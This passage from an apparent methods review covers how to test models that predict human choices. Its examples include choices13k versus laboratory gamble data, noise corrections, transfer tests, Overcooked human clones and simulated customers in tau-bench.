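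The safest check is to run a new experiment after the language model's training data ends and compare its score there with its score on similar older experiments. Changing the story and numbers in an old experiment takes less work, though people still have to answer the new version. The problem has grown since the Psych-101 training data went online, because newer language models may have trained on it. That could explain part of the improvement that Binz and colleagues found in successive base models. It is less of a problem for their comparison of assistants with the base models they were built from.

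Consent is the hardest of these problems to fix afterwards. Centaur's developers relied on the ethical approval that each original study had obtained. Someone who agreed to take a memory test and share the anonymous results may not have expected a company to train a model that imitates people. Researchers can read the original consent forms, sort the studies by what the forms allow, and ask an ethics board about the unclear ones. In new studies, they can ask participants for permission to use their data to train models, including commercial ones.

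Details such as age, nationality and diagnosis also make participants easier to identify. Before release, the researcher should count how many people share each combination of details, and merge or remove any that point to one person. Another useful check is to give the trained model the start of some training sessions and see whether it predicts the rest more accurately than it does for sessions from new people. Deleting someone's transcript after training does not remove its influence on the model, so participants need to know the deadline for withdrawing.

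## Testing whether a model has learned people or one dataset

Researchers usually test a behaviour model by training it on most of a dataset and predicting the rest. This detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned peculiarities of the whole dataset. The held-out answers come from the same recruits, who worked for the same pay and used the same web page.

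Suppose 95% of attentive people choose the better of two gambles, but a fifth of an online sample clicks at random. The observed rate falls to 86%. On held-out answers from that sample, a model that predicts 86% has a squared error of zero, and one that predicts 95% has a squared error of 0.008. These errors would be reversed if the models were tested only on attentive people.

A transfer test runs the model on another dataset from the same domain to check that it hasn't just learned the first one. If the model fails because the two datasets differ systematically, researchers call the problem dataset bias.

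### A theory learned from choices13k

Peterson and colleagues used choices13k to search for a better theory of risky choice. They trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last. If removing a restriction improved predictions on new problems, people's choices probably violated it.

| Network | What it could learn | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
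|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | How much each amount of money is worth | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | The same, plus how much weight each probability gets | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves for money and two for probability, combined according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained | Any rule that uses both gambles | 84.81% |

Peterson and colleagues also trained a network that could assign a gamble any value, as long as that value didn't depend on the other gamble. It predicted choices better than prospect theory, but the largest improvement came from giving the network both gambles together. They concluded that the value people put on a gamble depends on the alternative.

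The unconstrained network is hard to interpret, so the researchers built the mixture of theories as a substitute that is easier to understand. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the mixture ignores the amounts and predicts a fixed choice rate learned from the data.

They described the result as a "new, more accurate model of human decision-making". They repeated their main analyses on 1,000 problems with a new group of participants from Prolific and got similar results. The findings are therefore not specific to Mechanical Turk, but both groups answered online.

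Researchers still use choices13k to compare theories. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), a computer search for formulas found a version of prospect theory that was 82.4% accurate, compared with 82.33% for the network above. That is a difference of about six problems out of roughly 9,000.

### Testing the networks on laboratory choices

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compares choices13k with data from the 2015 choice-prediction competition, whose laboratory experiments had 446 students at two Israeli universities answer 150 problems of the same form. Thomas and colleagues rebuilt the network that Bourgin and colleagues had pretrained on BEAST, and trained several other models for comparison. The table gives each model's MSE, multiplied by 100, on test problems from both datasets.

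| Model | Human data used | Laboratory | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| BEAST alone | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network without pretraining | choices13k | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Unconstrained network of Peterson and colleagues | choices13k | 2.01 | 1.33 |

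Every model did worse on the dataset it had not learned from. Memorisation can't explain this, because the networks accurately predicted choices on new problems from their own dataset. A model trained on a very large dataset should also do well on a small one if people behave the same way in both. Thomas and colleagues therefore concluded that the students and the online participants had behaved differently.

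Pretraining on BEAST reduced the online network's error on laboratory choices from 1.94 to 1.38. But BEAST's parameters had been fitted to choices from the same laboratory experiments, so the improvement is not clear evidence that the theory captures something general.

### Where the two groups differed

Thomas and colleagues compared the predictions of a network trained on laboratory data with those of one trained on online data, using the choices13k problems. They compared predictions because the datasets share too few problems to compare the two groups' answers directly. The amounts and odds alone explained only 12% of the variation in the gap between the predictions. Adding simple comparisons of the gambles, such as the difference in average payoff, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological theory raised it to 58%.

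The most informative features measured how much better one gamble was than the other. When one was clearly better, the online network predicted a choice rate closer to 50%.

The answers themselves show the same pattern when one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. For example, a gamble with a 90% chance of $20 and a 10% chance of $5 dominates one with an 80% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $5. About 16% of the choices13k problems include a dominated gamble. In the laboratory, the middle 95% of choice rates for the dominating gamble ranged from 0.84 to 1.00, compared with 0.62 to 0.97 online.

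Part of this difference is sampling error. About 89 students answered each laboratory problem on average, while choices13k has about 16 people per problem. If the true rate were 92% everywhere and each person always repeated their first choice, the bottom of the range would be about 86% with 89 people and 75% with 16. Sampling error alone therefore doesn't explain a rate as low as 62%. Having fewer people per problem also wouldn't lower the top of the range, so online participants seem to have chosen the worse gamble more often.

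### Modelling the difference as noise

Thomas and colleagues then asked whether they could turn laboratory predictions into online ones by adding decision noise. In their model, some participants guess, and the rest choose as the students did but less consistently. If p is the laboratory network's prediction for a gamble, the model calculates

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.624 × log-odds))

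online rate = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × q

The number 0.276 is the share of participants who guess, and q is the choice rate among the others. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.624 has the same effect as reducing b in the noisy-choice formula to 62.4% of its laboratory value.

A laboratory prediction of 0.95, for example, has log-odds of ln(19) = 2.94. Multiplying by 0.624 gives 1.84, so q is 0.86. The guessers contribute 0.276 × 0.5 = 0.14 and the others 0.724 × 0.86 = 0.62, for a predicted online rate of 0.76. The same calculation turns 0.99 into 0.82 and 0.80 into 0.65, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

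The correction reduced the laboratory network's error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53. This closed 84% of the gap to the network trained only on choices13k, or 70% of the gap to the pretrained network, which had a lower error. On laboratory choices, the correction raised the error from 0.53 to 1.43, as expected if the students' choices were less noisy than those in choices13k.

However, Thomas and colleagues fitted the two numbers to the choices13k training answers, so the corrected network used some online data. The random forest used none and still reached 1.76. Some of the network's original error may therefore have come from overconfident predictions rather than noisy participants. Shrinking an overconfident model's predictions towards 50% improves them whatever the cause.

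The model also can't predict a rate above 86%, because half the guessers always pick the worse gamble. Observed rates for dominating gambles were sometimes higher. With 16 people per problem, chance can produce some of these higher rates, but perhaps fewer people also guess when the answer is obvious.

### What the noise model leaves open

The two groups differed in more than their attention. The students were in Israel, earned about 45 shekels on average and made 25 choices on each problem. The online participants were in the United States, earned $0.75 plus a bonus and made far fewer choices. Any of these differences could have affected how consistently people chose.

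The choices13k payment rule could make attentive people look like guessers, because it gave them no financial reason to prefer either gamble when both offered only losses. Fitting the noise model separately to problems with and without losses would test this. If the share of guessers were much higher on problems with losses, the payment rule would be a likely cause.

A fitted guessing share of 27.6% could mean that 27.6% of people guessed every time or that everyone guessed 27.6% of the time, since both would produce the same choice rates. Researchers could tell these cases apart using each participant's full record, because someone who always guesses would give the same answer five times in a row on only one problem in 16. The same-side exclusion rule in choices13k would not have removed people who always guess.

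Thomas and colleagues also caution against treating laboratory data as the correct standard. They cite one study in which Mechanical Turk workers did better on an attention check than laboratory participants. The better test dataset depends on whom the model has to predict. If those people are clicking through a website for small rewards, the noise in online data may be part of the behaviour to predict.

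### New people or new questions

The laboratory network had learned from only 90 problems, so many of the choices13k problems may have been unlike any of them. The new problems, as well as the new people, could have caused its failure.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) examined these separately in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using data from 44 groups of participants who stated the guaranteed amount they considered as good as a gamble. They compared two economic theories with two flexible machine-learning methods, one of them a random forest. When training and test data came from the same group, both machine-learning methods had slightly lower error than the theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Cumulative prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's.

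They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted to the second group's own data. If a model misses by $4 on average and the best fitted model misses by $2, the ratio is 2. The middle 90% of ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest's worst cases were therefore much worse, although it transferred just as well in good cases.

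The difference almost disappeared when Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had seen the same gambles. The flexible methods had trouble mainly with new gambles rather than new people. This result may not hold everywhere, since 30 of the 44 groups came from one international study.

Combining a behavioural theory with machine learning may give some of the advantages of both. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* reports that BEAST-GB, a machine-learning model that uses the predictions of the behavioural theory BEAST as input, generalises across experimental contexts.

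### Stand-ins for people in a simulator

Cloned models of *Overcooked* players raise the same problem, because researchers use them both to train and to test assistants. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared the clones published by Carroll and colleagues with the original players. For each run, they calculated a player's share of the onions put into pots and of the soups delivered. A player who put in every onion but delivered no soup would have shares of 100% and 0%. In the three kitchens they examined, the clones covered only a narrow part of the range of human play.

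The clones may also have copied a quirk of how the data was collected. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the recorded human actions were "do nothing", and that clones trained on them stay in one place most of the time. It suggests that the game ran too fast for people to react. If so, the clones' inactivity reflects the speed of the game rather than a human preference for standing still.

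Testing an assistant with a second clone, trained on runs held back from the first, doesn't solve this. Both clones learned from the same small group of players at the same game speed, so they are probably missing the same styles of play. Suppose 80% of people play in a style that both clones have learned and 20% play in another. Assistant A scores 200 with the familiar style and 50 with the other, while assistant B scores 180 with both. A would score higher than B with the second clone, but with people it would average 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, which is lower than B's 180.

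In Yu and colleagues' results, two assistants ranked differently with clones than with people. The researchers trained one assistant with some machine partners that pursued the game's score and others that pursued hidden goals of their own, such as handling tomatoes. In the hardest of the three kitchens, this assistant averaged 107 with the clones, and the best alternative averaged 110. With people, it averaged 157 and the alternative averaged 136. The size of the scores can't be compared between the two tests, because the researchers slowed the assistants down for people. Only 12 people played in each kitchen.

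*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* states that an assistant trained with a clone can easily exploit this kind of test. The paper therefore doesn't use a clone to score such assistants, and treats play with real people as the gold standard.

Tests with clones are still common. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses the 2019 recordings and sensibly keeps the test clone out of training, but that clone learns from only five runs in four of the kitchens and three in the fifth. *ROTATE* (2025) reports that its assistant matched or beat the best alternative in all five kitchens when paired with clones from the same recordings. This result is evidence that the assistant works with these clones, but not that it would do better with people.

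An assistant can fail when a person does something harmless that the recordings rarely contain. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes people playing with the agents of Carroll and colleagues in the simplest kitchen and leaving plates on several counters. The agents, including one trained with a human model, stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The trial was informal, but anyone can repeat it in a browser.

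Language models that play customers have similar limits. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. The language models also often rated the agents more favourably than people did.

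*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

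### A testing procedure

The first step is to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the sampling error in the test data. Researchers can randomly split the people who answered each problem into two halves and calculate the average squared difference between the halves' choice rates. Dividing this by four gives the sampling error of the full sample. If the average squared difference is 0.024, for example, the sampling error is 0.006, so a model with an MSE of 0.0091 has a real error of about 0.003. In choices13k, each half would contain only about eight people.

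A model whose error is well above the ceiling is missing something predictable in people's choices. A model at the ceiling may still be wrong in ways the researcher can detect only by collecting more answers per test problem. An error clearly below the ceiling suggests that test answers leaked into training. The ceiling doesn't detect careless participants, because even if a quarter of the sample guesses, two halves of it will have much the same choice rates.

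The next test is to hold out people, as Centaur's developers did. If the model predicts people it was trained on much better than new ones, it relies on what it learned about those individuals. That may be acceptable for a personal assistant, but not for a model that has to predict strangers.

The next step is to hold out a whole category of tasks, such as every gamble with a loss or one of the kitchens. Holding out random problems is not enough, because each one will have near neighbours in the training data. If the model does well on random problems but fails on the missing category, it has learned the familiar questions rather than a general pattern of choice, and a wider range of questions will help more than extra answers to the old ones.

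Keeping the test answers secret stops researchers from adjusting a model until it passes. The organisers of the 2018 competition withheld 60 new problems and their results until after the deadline, according to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. Of the 20 submitted models, the only one that used no psychological theory came 16th. The ranking near the top was less certain, because 14 models did not predict significantly worse than the winner.

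The researcher can then test the model on a sample recruited in another way, such as students in a laboratory or members of another panel. If both samples answer the same few hundred problems, which Thomas and colleagues couldn't arrange with existing data, the researcher can compare the human answers before involving the model. With 100 people per problem in each sample, chance alone produces an average squared difference of up to 0.005 between the samples' choice proportions.

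If the human answers differ by more than that, the cause is the participants, the payment or the interface, and repeating some problems with only one of these changed will help identify which one. If the answers agree but the model fails on the new sample, the problem is in the model or in how the researcher coded the new data. If adjusting b and the share of guessers removes most of the error, the model may have the right preferences but the wrong amount of noise. Otherwise, it needs fine-tuning on answers from the new sample.

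Agreement across samples can also mislead. *How Many Mechanisms?* applied the same eight rules of choice to three datasets with different problems, designs and participants, and found the same broad pattern in all three. But most of the score came from a minimum that one of the rules produces mechanically, so researchers should run the same analysis on random choices and count only the amount by which the real score exceeds the random one.

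The next test uses cases with a known right answer, which may be too rare to affect the average error. For gambles, one such case is a choice between $10 and $5. A behaviour model should match the small share of people who take the $5. If it predicts that a quarter of people will take it, the model probably learned from careless answers. If it predicts that nobody will, it may have learned a theory rather than how people behave.

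To test an assistant, a researcher can write a program that plays a partner with one strong habit. Yu and colleagues wrote one that only puts tomatoes into pots, in a kitchen where mixed tomato and onion soup earns nothing. Their assistant scored 278 with this partner, while the three alternatives scored between 16 and 23. The clones could not have revealed the alternatives' failure, because they only work in kitchens that serve onion soup. An assistant that fails such a test follows its own plan without responding to its partner.

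The final test uses real participants, who do the task the model is for. Yu and colleagues let 60 volunteers play freely with each assistant and rank the assistants before asking the volunteers to score as highly as possible. Free play can reveal faults that people would work around when trying for a high score. If an assistant passes every earlier test and fails this one, people are probably reacting to it in ways that no recording contains. The researcher can add these sessions to the training data, but will then need new participants for the next test.
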